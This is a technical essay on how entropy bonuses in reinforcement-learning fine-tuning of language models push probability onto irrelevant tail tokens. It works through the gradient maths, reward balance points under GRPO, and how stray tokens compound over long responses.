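Even when the entropy gradient pulls equally on the rival and the tail, they don't gain equal probability. If each logit is a separate parameter and the tail holds 1% of the probability, a small step of gradient ascent moves about 94% of the probability that leaves the top token to the rival and 6% to the tail. If the tail holds 2%, it receives 15%. So when a good alternative exists, the entropy bonus at first mostly shifts probability to that alternative, as its users want.

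That stops once the alternative has caught up. If the two sensible tokens have 49.5% each and the tail has 1%, the entropy is 0.86 nats and the dividing line is at 42%. Both sensible tokens are now above the line, so the gradient lowers both their logits, and all the probability they lose goes to the tail.

At a position with only one sensible token, any increase in entropy has to come from the tail. Wang and colleagues measured entropy below 0.01 nats at many positions, where the total probability spread evenly over the tail could be at most about 0.05%. A tail with that much probability has a pull of about 0.01, a twentieth of the pull of a rival token with 10% probability. In a model with so little leakage, an entropy bonus should at first act mainly on real choices between sensible tokens.

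The pull is weak at first but grows with the leak. With one sensible token, it rises from 0.01 at a leak of 0.05% to a maximum of 3.0 at about 46%. If gradient ascent again acts on separate logits, a leak of 0.5% doubles in about a ninth of the steps that a leak of 0.05% needs. If nothing opposes the bonus, entropy rises slowly for a long time and then climbs abruptly.

### One hidden state behind every logit

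A real network computes all the logits at a position from one hidden state $h$, so they are not separate parameters. The hidden state is a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers that summarises the text so far. For every token $v$, the output layer stores a vector $w_v$ of the same length, and the token's logit is the dot product $z_v = w_v \cdot h$. Any change in the hidden state therefore moves all 150,000 logits at once.

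The chain rule gives the entropy gradient on the hidden state as the sum of the output vectors, each multiplied by the gradient on its logit. The logit gradients always add up to zero, so for one top token, one rival and an even tail, the sum reduces to

$$\nabla_h H = a\,(w_{\text{rival}} - w_{\text{top}}) + b\,(\bar{w}_{\text{tail}} - w_{\text{top}})$$

where $a$ is the rival's pull, $b$ is the tail's pull and $\bar{w}_{\text{tail}}$ is the average output vector of the tail tokens. The 150,000 tiny pushes combine into one term whose weight is the tail's total pull. This is why the crossover in the table matters for a network: above it, the term that points towards the average tail token has the larger weight.

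The weights alone don't determine which term has more effect, because the two difference vectors may differ in length. Interchangeable tokens may well have similar output vectors. If so, $w_{\text{rival}} - w_{\text{top}}$ would be short, and the tail's term would have more effect even below the calculated crossover. But averaging over many tail tokens cancels much of what is specific to each, which shortens the tail's difference vector too. The outcome therefore has to be measured for each model.

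Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, studied how the output layer distorts gradients during backpropagation. If the hidden state has $D$ numbers, gradients can reach it along only $D$ independent directions in logit space, far fewer than the number of tokens in the vocabulary. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models, 95% to 99% of the size of the logit gradient was in directions that can't reach the hidden state. The part that got through was only loosely aligned with the original gradient (cosine similarity mostly between 0.1 and 0.3).

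In Llama-3.1-70B, a larger share of the surviving gradient's magnitude also fell on low-probability tokens, where it looked like noise. An update meant for a few head tokens therefore changes tail logits too. An entropy gradient passes through the same layer, so it should have a similar side effect. However, Godey and Artzi measured the gradient of ordinary next-token prediction on web text, not of an entropy bonus, and noise moves some tail logits up and others down. Their result shows that tail logits are coupled to head logits, but not that the tail logits rise together.

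In *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, Murugan (2026) accepts that part of the gradient doesn't reach the hidden state but disputes that it is lost, since it still trains the output layer's own vectors. When Murugan removed that part from the output layer's updates in a small byte-level model, validation loss rose from 2.26 to 2.89. Training can therefore correct individual tokens through the output layer even when the hidden state can't single them out.

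Murugan also added output classes that were never the correct answer, which raised the total number of classes from 256 to 4,096, and the loss barely changed (2.259 against 2.264). A large set of useless options is therefore not harmful in itself, at least in a model of this size. Next-token prediction lowers the logit of every wrong token in proportion to its probability, whereas an entropy bonus raises the logit of every token that is rarer than average.

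### Logit scale as a shared direction

The simplest way to change all logits together is to rescale them. Raising the temperature $T$ shrinks them all, and a network can get the same effect by producing smaller logits.

Let $x_v = z_v/T$. A small increase in $\ln T$ lowers each $x_v$ in proportion to $x_v$ itself. The surprisal surplus $-\ln p_v - H$ equals $\bar{x} - x_v$, where $\bar{x}$ is the average of $x$ under the model's own probabilities. Combining this with the logit gradient gives

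$$\frac{dH}{d\ln T} = -\sum_v x_v\, p_v(-\ln p_v - H) = \sum_v p_v\, x_v(x_v - \bar{x}) = \text{Var}\!\left(\frac{z}{T}\right)$$

The variance is calculated from the logits divided by the temperature, with each token weighted by its probability. Because variance squares each token's distance from the average, it gives the tail much more influence than a uniform shift does. In the example with a 1% leak, the variance is 3.03, and the tail accounts for 85% of it. The tail's share overtakes the rival's at a leak of about 0.11%, a tenth of the earlier crossover.

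Raising the temperature by 10% increases the rival's probability from 9% to 10.5% and the tail's total probability from 1% to 4.2%. Entropy roughly doubles, from 0.48 to 1.01 nats. The tail grows so much because its logits are about 16 below the top token's, and shrinking every gap by a tenth reduces the largest gaps the most. If the 1% were spread over only 65 tokens, the tail would grow to 2.1%, still a much larger relative increase than the rival's.

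*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies entropy neurons, which are components in the last layer of language models that make this kind of adjustment. Before the output layer, a model normalises its hidden state, in effect dividing it by its size. An entropy neuron adds to the hidden state in directions that have very little direct effect on any logit. The addition makes the hidden state larger, so the division shrinks all the logits.

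To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues fixed single neurons in GPT-2 Small at their average activation, with and without letting the normalisation respond. Holding the normalisation constant removed much of the effect on the model's loss for six entropy neurons, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. One of the six raises entropy when the input repeats itself and the model would otherwise be very confident. Holding its activation down in such text cut entropy by up to 70%. They found entropy neurons in several model families, in models as large as LLaMA2 7B.

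They also identified token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training text. One of these neurons, in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, increases entropy by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. It controls the tail almost directly, although its effect on a token depends on how rare the token is in general, not on whether it fits the context.

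These are older models, and none was trained with an entropy bonus in these experiments. The results show that a few parameters can change the entropy of the whole distribution while hardly affecting which token ranks first. Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus could use the same components, and the formula for temperature suggests that this would increase entropy a lot, but Stolfo and colleagues did not test whether it happens.

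### Small gradients and the Adam optimiser

The gradient on a single tail logit is tiny, but developers usually train large models with the Adam optimiser, which divides each parameter's average recent gradient by the square root of its average squared gradient. A parameter with a tiny but steady gradient can then move about as far per step as one with a large gradient.

This could undo some of the protection from the factor $p_v$, mainly in the output layer, where each tail token has its own weights. The entropy gradient on those weights is small but nearly always has the same sign, because an irrelevant token is rarer than average at almost every position.

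Two things limit the effect. First, Adam adds a small constant, $10^{-8}$ by default, to the divisor in its update. With a bonus coefficient of 0.001 and a uniform 1% leak, the bonus contributes a gradient of about $10^{-9}$ for a hidden-state component of size 1. If no other gradient acted on the weight, the constant would reduce the step to roughly a tenth of its full size. Second, gradients from the reward act on the same weights, and because their signs vary, they increase the divisor more than they increase the average gradient. This is an estimate from Adam's formula, and actual steps will depend on the batch and on how often the token appears in rollouts.

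*Correlation-Aware Exploration* leaves the optimiser out of its bound and notes that a full account would have to include it. It also notes that gradient clipping, a common safeguard that caps the overall size of an update, doesn't change the update's direction. Clipping can therefore slow the growth of a leak without redirecting the bonus towards sensible tokens. The hidden-state route doesn't need Adam's rescaling, because the small pushes have already added up by the time they reach the shared parameters.

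### Exact entropy and the sampled estimate

All of this assumes that the training software computes entropy over the full vocabulary. It could instead use only the token the model sampled, which takes less compute. Since entropy is the average surprisal, the surprisal $-\ln p_a$ of the sampled token $a$ is an unbiased estimate of it.

Common training code computes the exact value. verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning of language models, has a function that takes all the logits at a position and returns

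$$H = \ln\sum_v e^{z_v} - \sum_v p_v z_v$$

which is the full-vocabulary entropy in a numerically stable form. To save memory, a second version processes 2,048 positions at a time. DI-engine, a general reinforcement learning library, also takes the entropy bonus in its PPO code from the exact entropy of the distribution. The code that OpenDILab publishes for LightRFT, its fine-tuning framework, computes entropy over the vocabulary at each token position.

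Another function in verl's file divides the logits by the sampling temperature, but the lines below that step for applying top-k and top-p cutoffs are commented out, with a note to add them back. Entropy computed from these logits covers the whole vocabulary, even if the rollouts were sampled with a top-p cutoff. The entropy bonus can then raise the probability of tokens that are never sampled, and this increase won't be visible in the rollouts until someone samples without the cutoff.

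In that case, the sampled estimate would give no upward push to tokens outside the nucleus, because they are never sampled. Without a cutoff, the two methods have the same expected value and, with the right gradient formula, the same expected gradient, so sampling offers no systematic protection against the tail. The sampled estimate is just much noisier. In the 1% example, surprisal averages 0.48 nats with a standard deviation of 1.74, mostly because of the one draw in a hundred that has a surprisal of 16.5.

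The gradient formula is easy to get wrong. Zhang, Vuong and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Entropy for Policy Gradient with Multidimensional Action Space*, show that differentiating the estimate $-\ln p_a$ does not give an unbiased estimate of the entropy gradient. Its expected value is in fact zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\nabla \ln p_a\right] = -\sum_a p_a \frac{\nabla p_a}{p_a} = -\nabla\sum_a p_a = 0$$

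because the probabilities always sum to one. A bonus implemented this way adds noise and, on average, no push towards higher entropy. The correct estimate multiplies by the surprisal once more, giving $-\ln p_a \nabla \ln p_a$.

Zhang and colleagues compared entropy estimates in a grid game where five hunters, each with nine moves, try to catch rabbits. The hunters have 59,049 joint actions, comparable to the size of a small vocabulary. The policy chooses the hunters' moves one after another, as a language model chooses tokens. Using $-\ln p$ of the sampled action as the entropy bonus sometimes gave worse results than no bonus. Computing the exact entropy of each hunter's move, given the moves already chosen, always improved results. With the best network, it shortened the average game by 45%.

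The exact method also ignores how earlier choices affect the uncertainty of later ones, because it only adds up the entropy gradients at each step. Zhang and colleagues derive a correction term that credits each choice with the entropy that follows it, but it made no significant difference in their game. In a language model, the correction could worsen the leak of probability to tail tokens. If a stray token makes the model's later predictions uncertain, the term would reward that token for all the entropy after it.

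## Why the reward often fails to pull the probability back

The reward often fails to keep the probability of irrelevant tokens low because training feedback is far from perfect. With perfect feedback, the reward would usually counteract the entropy bonus, since an irrelevant token can ruin an answer and a ruined answer earns no reward.

### The balance point under perfect feedback

Take a single position and let $Q_v$ be the expected reward after choosing token $v$. The policy that maximises $\sum_v p_v Q_v + \beta H$ can't improve by moving a little probability from one token to another, which means that $Q_v - \beta \ln p_v$ has the same value for every token. Solving for the probabilities gives

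$$p_v = \frac{e^{Q_v/\beta}}{\sum_u e^{Q_u/\beta}}$$

Shen uses this formula to prove the bound on lost reward. Advantages differ from $Q_v$ only by a constant, so they give the same policy.

Now suppose there is one sensible token and $N$ tail tokens, each of which lowers the expected reward by $\Delta$. The odds of drawing from the tail are then

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} = N e^{-\Delta/\beta}$$

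and the tail as a whole matches the sensible token when $\Delta = \beta \ln N$. For $\beta = 0.005$ and $N = 150{,}000$, that is about 0.06. GRPO averages its reward term over the tokens of a response, as the bonus does, so the coefficient that a developer sets can go straight into this formula.

| Expected reward lost by choosing a tail token | Tail mass under the best policy |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.03% |
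| 0.08 | 1.7% |
| 0.07 | 11% |
| 0.06 | 48% |
| 0.05 | 87% |

A token that always turns a right answer into a wrong one lowers the reward by 1. With that penalty, the tail would hold about $10^{-82}$ of the probability, so a clear reward should be enough to suppress it. But if the model can nearly always recover from an odd syllable and finish the solution, the syllable may lower the expected reward by only 0.02. The best policy under the combined objective then scatters most of its probability over the vocabulary.

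### Feedback comes mostly from rare draws

Training doesn't have access to $Q_v$. It has one sampled token per position and an advantage for the whole response. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, write out what one policy-gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ does to the logits if each is a separate parameter:

$$z_v' = z_v + \eta A\,(\mathbb{1}[v = a] - p_v)$$

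where $a$ is the sampled token and $\mathbb{1}[v=a]$ is 1 for that token and 0 for the others. Jin and colleagues derive the same rule for GRPO, with an extra factor for clipping. A positive advantage raises the sampled token's logit and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's own probability. A negative advantage does the reverse.

At a given position, the sensible token might have 99% of the probability, with the remaining 1% spread evenly over 150,000 tail tokens. If the model draws a tail token and the response fails, the training step lowers that token's logit and raises the sensible token's logit by $0.99\,\eta|A|$, which shrinks the whole tail. If the model draws the sensible token, its logit moves by only $0.01\,\eta A$. When both cases are weighted by frequency, 99% of the reward's expected correction comes from the 1% of draws that land in the tail. If the tail had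 only 0.05% of the probability, the model would have to visit the position about 2,000 times to get one such draw. It may visit only once, because responses to the same prompt soon diverge. The entropy bonus doesn't depend on which token is drawn, since the software computes it from the full distribution on every visit.

A particular tail token in this example comes up once in 15 million draws. In one of Shen's setups, a training step covers 512 prompts with 16 responses each, and each response has at most 3,072 tokens, for a maximum of about 25 million tokens. Even if every position put 1% of its probability on the tail, a given tail token would appear only about twice in the whole step. The reward can therefore lower the tail's total probability, but it provides almost no signal about which tail tokens are useful. If the rollouts use a top-p cutoff that leaves only the sensible token, the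 correction disappears.

The reward's effect at such a position is mostly noise. If two of eight rollouts are correct, the sensible token's logit rises by $0.017\,\eta$ in a correct rollout and falls by $0.006\,\eta$ in a wrong one, even if the mistake was a thousand tokens away. The bonus, at $\beta = 0.005$, lowers the same logit by only $0.0008\,\eta$, but it does so on every visit, while the changes from the reward largely cancel over many visits.

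Jin and colleagues tested the effect of the advantage's sign by training one run only on tokens with zero or negative advantages and another only on tokens with zero or positive advantages. The first ended with an entropy of 0.88 nats and the second with 0.015, compared with 0.018 for ordinary GRPO. This confirms that penalising sampled tokens spreads probability over the others. The group measured only total entropy, so the result doesn't show whether the probability went to irrelevant tokens. Under the update rule, as with the entropy gradient, most of it would go to a plausible rival if there is one, and otherwise all of it would go to the tail.

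### Stray tokens in successful responses

A response that contains a stray token can still reach the right answer, and GRPO then reinforces the stray token along with the rest. Zhang and colleagues calculate how one sampled update changes the entropy at its position, to first order:

$$\Delta H \approx \eta A\left[-p_a(H + \ln p_a) + \sum_v p_v^2\,(H + \ln p_v)\right]$$

In the example with a 1% leak, reinforcing the sensible token lowers entropy by about $0.0016\,\eta A$, and reinforcing a stray one raises it by about $0.16\,\eta A$. One harmless stray token in a correct response therefore offsets about a hundred reinforcements of the sensible token. Since the model samples from the tail about once in a hundred times, the two effects cancel if stray tokens lead to correct responses as often as sensible ones. The reward reduces the leak only to the extent that stray tokens make a correct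 response less likely.

The group's predictions closely matched the entropy changes it measured during training, and a small fraction of updates accounted for a large share of the total change. However, the formula treats each position in isolation, so it leaves out any effect an update has at other positions.

### Problems the model cannot solve

With rewards of 0 and 1, a wrong token can lower the expected reward by at most the chance of success the model had before choosing it. When that chance is small, even perfect feedback penalises the token only slightly. With $\beta = 0.005$, the tail tokens together end up with more probability than the sensible token whenever the chance of success is below 6%, even if every tail token is certain to ruin the response. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies rare successes and lowers this threshold to about 2.3% for groups of eight.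 The same problem arises within a single response once a solution has gone wrong beyond repair. Every next token then has an expected reward of zero, so the sensible token's true advantage is no higher than any other's.

When all rollouts in a group get the same grade, their advantages are zero, but the entropy bonus still acts on them. In a group of eight, this happens 43% of the time at a success rate of 90% and 66% of the time at 5%. If probability leaking into the tail starts to spoil answers to an easy prompt, the first failure in a group of eight gets an advantage of −2.65 and the seven correct rollouts get +0.38 each, so the correction is late but strong. On a prompt where every rollout already fails, a larger leak can't lower the reward, so there is no correction.

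Because the network uses the same parameters at every position and for every prompt, a leak that grows on problems the model can't solve could spread to easy ones. Success rates on the easy problems would then fall, and more prompts would drop below the limit. If the output became so garbled that every rollout failed, GRPO's formula would make all advantages zero, and only the bonus and any KL penalty towards the starting model would still affect the update. The spread from hard problems to easy ones is an inference. It is plausible given how the output layer couples logits, but none of these experiments isolates it.

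### Entropy surges in agent training

Reward updates can also raise entropy without an entropy bonus. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trained language models as agents that act over many turns, using GRPO and a variant called GIGPO. The tasks were household chores in a text world (ALFWorld), purchases in a simulated online shop (WebShop) and questions that required searches. The paper's listed settings include a KL penalty and no entropy bonus.

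Entropy first fell while the models learned the format for valid actions. As reward levelled off, entropy rose sharply, subsided and rose again, unlike the steady collapse typical of single-turn mathematics. During the surges, the probability of correct and validly formatted trajectories fell. The models repeated sentences more often and selected product attributes that weren't on the page. Some of these habits continued after the surges, apparently because trajectories containing them could still succeed and earn reward. In one run of Llama 3.2 1B on WebShop, the reward fell to zero and the final success rate was 0%.

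Li and colleagues explain the surges by interference between similar trajectories. Correct and incorrect attempts at an agent task have much of their text in common, and their hidden states overlap, so an update that makes a wrong attempt less likely also makes correct ones less likely. The group proves that entropy changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -\text{Cov}\!\left(\ln \pi(y),\; \frac{d}{dt}\ln \pi(y)\right)$$

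where $y$ is a complete trajectory. Entropy therefore rises when the most probable trajectories are the ones losing probability.

The evidence for interference is fairly good. Just before one surge on WebShop, the gradients of trajectories with negative advantages overlapped more with the rest of their group than those of successful trajectories did. This pattern had largely disappeared after the surge. Adding a training loss that teaches the model to represent correct and incorrect trajectories differently made the surges smaller and raised the failed Llama run's success rate from 0% to 79.7%.

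The study is weaker evidence about the tail, because repeated sentences and invented product attributes consist of ordinary tokens, and the group didn't measure how much probability went to irrelevant ones. It does establish that the reward term can't be relied on to push entropy down. An entropy bonus would presumably add to such a surge in entropy, but no run in the study tests this.

### Credit for later entropy

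The balance point of 0.06 assumes a local bonus, which takes the positions in the rollout as given and differentiates the entropy at each one. Code that simply adds the token entropies of a rollout to the loss works this way. A cumulative bonus also includes the correction term that Zhang, Vuong and colleagues derived, which credits each token with the entropy that follows it. Shen gives the full gradient for a language model's response:

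$$\nabla H_{\text{response}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{T} \nabla \ln \pi(a_h \mid s_h) \sum_{t=h}^{T} \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The inner sum runs from position $h$ to the end of the response, so the bonus can reward a stray token for causing later confusion. With $\beta = 0.005$, a stray token that raises entropy by 0.3 nats at each of the next 1,000 positions adds $0.005 \times 300 = 1.5$ to the bonus, more than the whole reward for a correct answer. In general, a stray token that adds $G$ nats of later entropy moves the balance point from $\beta \ln N$ to $\beta(\ln N + G)$. At the same $\beta$, a token that is certain to ruin the answer reaches this point at $G = 188$, or about 0.19 nats at each of 1,000 positions.

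A local bonus can still raise entropy at the confused positions that follow a stray token, but it doesn't reward the stray token for that entropy. This is a strong reason to prefer the local bonus for long responses, even though its gradient is only part of the true gradient.

### Shen's two bounds

Shen approaches the same problem by asking how good a policy must be once training has nearly stalled, meaning the gradient's size is at most some small number $\delta$. Both results assume every logit is a separate parameter, so neither covers a leak that spreads between positions.

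Proposition 1, which covers training without a bonus, links entropy to gradient size. It also states that the policy falls short of the best possible reward by at most $\delta/C$, where $C$ is the probability of the most likely optimal response, divided by the number of prompts and the square root of the response length. Since $C$ depends on the probability of an entire response, it is usually tiny. For example, a correct response of 4,000 tokens with an average surprisal of 0.05 nats per token has a probability of $e^{-200}$. The bound is therefore too loose to be of much use in real training, but it does show that training can stall far from the best result if the policy almost never produces a correct response.

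Proposition 2 adds a cumulative bonus with coefficient $\lambda$. The shortfall is then at most

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2\lambda C_\lambda} + \lambda T \ln\frac{V}{|A^*|^{1/T}}$$

where $T$ is the response length, $V$ the vocabulary size and $|A^*|$ the number of optimal responses. The first term is the benefit of the bonus. It depends on $\delta^2$ instead of $\delta$, so it shrinks faster as training settles. However, $C_\lambda$ contains the square of the smallest probability that the policy gives to any token, which for a vocabulary of 150,000 can't exceed about $4 \times 10^{-11}$. The benefit that is real for a game with a few actions is therefore practically unreachable for a language model, at least according to this bound.

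The second term bounds the task reward that can be lost to the entropy bonus. With $\lambda = 0.005$, 4,000 tokens and one correct response, it is about 238. The task reward is at most 1, so no policy can fall short by more than 1, and a bound of 238 is uninformative. It is so large because the proof allows for a policy that is uniform over the vocabulary at all 4,000 positions. A more realistic average entropy of 0.3 nats gives 6, which is still too large to be useful. The bound also doesn't predict the actual loss. In Shen's own runs, with a coefficient of 0.002 and responses of up to 3,072 tokens, the term is as high as 73, yet the model trained with the bonus scored within half a point of plain GRPO on MATH500.

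The toy problem that accompanies the theory has 100,000 actions, and the policy takes a single step. Optimal actions earn a reward of 1, another 500 earn 0.2, and the rest earn nothing. Shen averaged the results over 20 runs and searched for the best coefficient for each case.

The bonus helped with 10 or 15 optimal actions but not with 5 or 1. Missing feedback is a more likely cause than the second term of Proposition 2, which is too small to explain the difference. The selected coefficients were between 0.0005 and 0.0007, so the term is at most 0.008. Even with a bonus, training can't reinforce an action it hasn't sampled. Given how the test sets its initial logits, about one in 40 batches of 64 draws should at first contain an optimal action if there are 15 of them, and about one in 600 if there is only one.

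The test also starts from an unusual policy. Actions that earn no reward have nearly 99% of the initial probability, whereas in a trained language model the tail has a fraction of a percent at most token positions. The test is a fair way to check whether a bonus helps find rare good actions among many bad ones, but it doesn't show a small tail probability growing into a large one.

### An entropy measure with a bounded error

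The logarithm of the vocabulary size in these results comes from the usual (Shannon) entropy. Lee, Choi and Oh (2017), in *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization*, compared it with sparse Tsallis entropy, which for one position is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \sum_v p_v^2\right)$$

"Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization for Reinforcement Learning" proves that the performance loss caused by a Shannon bonus grows with the logarithm of the number of actions, while the loss under sparse Tsallis entropy has a constant bound. Intuitively, the bound is constant because sparse Tsallis entropy never exceeds one half, however many actions there are.

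With a Tsallis coefficient of $\alpha$ and perfect feedback, the best policy gives the tail exactly zero probability once the reward lost by choosing a tail token, $\Delta$, is at least $\alpha$. This threshold has no factor of $\ln N$. As $\Delta$ falls below $\alpha$, the tail's total probability rises gradually, to roughly $1 - \Delta/\alpha$. A softmax policy can't reach exactly zero, and the Tsallis gradient still pushes probability slightly towards the tail. With 1% of the probability in the tail, though, this push is about a seventeenth as strong as the Shannon one for the same coefficient. Lee and colleagues reported faster convergence and better performance than existing methods, but on conventional reinforcement learning problems, so their experiments don't establish that switching to Tsallis entropy would help a language model.

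### Why one coefficient doesn't stay balanced

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, argues that a fixed bonus has no stable setting. The ordinary updates reduce entropy more strongly at some points in training than at others, while the bonus coefficient stays the same. A coefficient that balances them at step 50 may be too weak at step 200 or too strong at step 400.

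This can't be the whole explanation, because it would apply equally to robots and games, where Shen notes that a constant coefficient often works. The rest of the explanation is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose the reward lost by sampling a stray token falls by a quarter, from 0.08 to 0.06, perhaps because the current problems are harder. With 150,000 tail tokens and $\beta = 0.005$, the tail mass under the best policy rises from 1.7% to 48%. In a game with 18 bad actions and a coefficient that gives the same initial tail mass, the same relative fall raises it to only 9%. A change that turns a tolerable leak into a disastrous one in a language model can therefore have a much smaller effect in a game.

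The argument rules out a constant coefficient that holds entropy at a chosen level throughout training. A constant coefficient could still be small enough to do no harm, but it might then be too small to prevent collapse.

The experimental support is thin but consistent. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer questions with a search tool. Without entropy control, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. A large entropy bonus produced incoherent noise. A smaller one also failed, but the book describes that failure once as a return of the collapse and once as a slower explosion after a temporary peak. These were single runs. In Shen's GRPO run with a constant entropy coefficient, entropy was steady at first and then swung widely after about step 200, while performance levelled off. Shen's AEnt method therefore adjusts the coefficient during training.

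## How sampling compounds the leak over a long response

A language model samples a new token at every position, so even if the leak is tiny, a response thousands of tokens long has thousands of chances to include an irrelevant token.

### The chance of a clean response

Suppose the tail holds the same probability $\varepsilon$ at every position. The first token comes from the head with probability $1-\varepsilon$, the second does so with the same probability, and so on to the end. A response of $T$ tokens therefore contains no tail token with probability

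$$(1-\varepsilon)^T \approx e^{-\varepsilon T}$$

The table gives this probability for several leaks and lengths.

| Leak per position | 100 tokens | 512 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 96% | 72% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 95% | 66% | 3.8% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 60% | 1.7% | about 0 |
| 4.3% | 1.2% | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

A 0.1% leak adds only 0.02 nats to the entropy of a position with one sensible token, even when the leak is spread over all 150,000 tokens. That increase is easy to miss in a training log, but with the same leak at every position, only 1.7% of 4,096-token responses contain no stray token. Doubling the length squares the probability of a clean response. Because the bonus averages entropy over the response, a given leak adds the same amount to the bonus at any length.

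Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, use this formula to explain why entropy bonuses do badly in long reasoning. They assert, without measuring it, that an agent in a grid world can often recover from a bad move, whereas one semantic error in a chain of reasoning often invalidates everything after it.

An older argument about language models has the same form. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Yann LeCun and others argued in 2023 that errors must accumulate in long outputs. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, only 37% of 100-token outputs are entirely correct. But current models routinely write thousands of coherent tokens, so at least one of the argument's assumptions is false.

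### From a stray token to a failed response

The formula holds even if errors are not independent, because it covers a response only up to its first tail token. Variation in the leak within a response hardly matters, because the result depends almost entirely on the average leak. If the leak is 0.5% at one position in five and zero elsewhere, 1.6% of 4,096-token responses stay clean, compared with 1.7% if it is 0.1% everywhere. Variation between prompts matters much more. If half the prompts have no leak and the other half leak 0.2% at each position, the average is again 0.1%, but half of all responses stay clean.

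A stray token may not make the whole response fail. If each sampled tail token ruins the response with probability $r$, the response avoids failure with probability $(1-r\varepsilon)^T$. A model that recovers from nine in ten stray tokens and has a 0.1% leak is therefore as likely to fail as a model that never recovers and has a 0.01% leak, for responses of the same length.

Arbuzov and colleagues make a related objection, that only some tokens are decisive. They estimate that 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context or carry the argument, and they give these key tokens a separate error rate:

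$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

where $n$ is the length and $k$ the number of key tokens. If $k$ grows slowly and $e_{\text{non}}$ falls towards zero as context accumulates, reliability declines much more slowly than the simple formula predicts. They describe this as a synthesis of other people's findings, and they haven't fitted it to data.

The argument is less reassuring for a model trained with an entropy bonus, because the bonus works against the fall in $e_{\text{non}}$. If 91% of 4,096 positions are ordinary and each still has a 0.1% chance of sampling a token that ruins the response, only 2.4% of responses avoid sampling one at those positions.

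However, the leak does little harm in ordinary models. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, ran coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. At temperature 1, Qwen3.5-9B agents resolved 34 of 100 issues when sampling from the full vocabulary, and between 33 and 37 with each of six rules that cut off the tail. If one draw in 10,000 were fatal, an agent that wrote 10,000 tokens would fail 63% of the time from this alone. So either the normal leak is very small or the agents usually recover from bad draws.

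Raising the temperature enlarges the leak. At temperature 1.5, agents sampling from the full vocabulary resolved none of the 100 issues, while agents sampling only from tokens whose logits were within one standard deviation of the highest resolved 45. Most of the damage was to the format of commands, which a single stray character or broken quotation mark can make unreadable.

A higher temperature also evens out the probabilities of the likely tokens, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tail. To separate the two effects, Roush and colleagues chose the allowed tokens at temperature 1 and applied the higher temperature only to those. With three of the rules for choosing tokens, the quality of long stories stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 out of 10 up to temperature 3, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 when temperature was applied first, as is usual. Nearly all the damage therefore came from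 allowing tail tokens rather than from extra randomness among sensible ones. The change helped little or not at all with top-p and top-k, whose candidate sets already include tail tokens at temperature 1.

Other groups have tested recovery by planting errors in a solution. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), a model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, a second model changed a number or an operator, and the first model continued from the altered text as if it were its own. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which used a similar design, models corrected the planted error in 27% of continuations. The true recovery rate is probably higher, because models sometimes continued correctly without mentioning the error.

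A wrong number is still a plausible token, so it may affect a model differently from a stray syllable. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) comes closer to the stray syllable, using inputs in which irrelevant text interrupts a sentence or a key word is missing. Models sometimes continued as if the input were intact, and even small models trained only on clean sequences could do this. This ability could fail without any outward sign.

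Some rare tokens even help prevent repetition. When Roush and colleagues forced ten models to write 16,000 tokens of fiction at temperature 1, five of the six rules for cutting the tail left 95% to 100% of the texts stuck in a repetition loop, compared with 41% when they sampled from the full vocabulary. The benefit was small, though, because text quality fell to about 2.5 out of 10 whichever rule they used.

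### Stray tokens and later entropy

Once the model samples a tail token, that token becomes part of the context for every later prediction. The text now looks less like the training data, so the model may be less sure how to continue. Its next distributions would then be flatter, making more tail tokens likely. If this repeats, $\varepsilon$ would grow along the response, and the first tail token would do damage beyond its own position.

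The best evidence comes from measuring entropy along generated text. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found that the entropy of each new word rose as GPT-2 and an older recurrent network generated text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* repeated the measurement on four model families with up to 72 billion parameters, using 5,000 samples of up to 1,024 tokens for each model and dataset. Entropy again rose with position when the models continued their own text. On human text, their average surprisal stayed flat or fell slightly, so something in the models' own output makes them less certain, rather than later positions being harder to predict. For encyclopedia articles and stories, larger models were affected about as much as smaller ones.

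The paper's hypothesis is that a model occasionally draws a rare token and derails. Its toy model switches to a high-entropy distribution once the context contains a token that appeared only once in its training data, so average entropy grows in proportion to the chance of drawing such a token. The toy model predicts fairly well how the problem changes with model size, but it doesn't rule out a gradual drift over many ordinary tokens. A direct test would be to replace one sensible token with a stray one and compare the entropy that follows with and without the change.

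These results are also for base models, which are trained only to predict text. Instruction tuning lowers entropy, and the largest tuned models' entropy was lower than their surprisal on human text. A cascade may therefore be more likely when reinforcement learning starts from a base model.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that this kind of chain reaction may explain entropy explosions, but they don't test this idea. It can't be the whole explanation, because their trained model's distribution was already nearly uniform at the first token of a response, before any stray token could have appeared.

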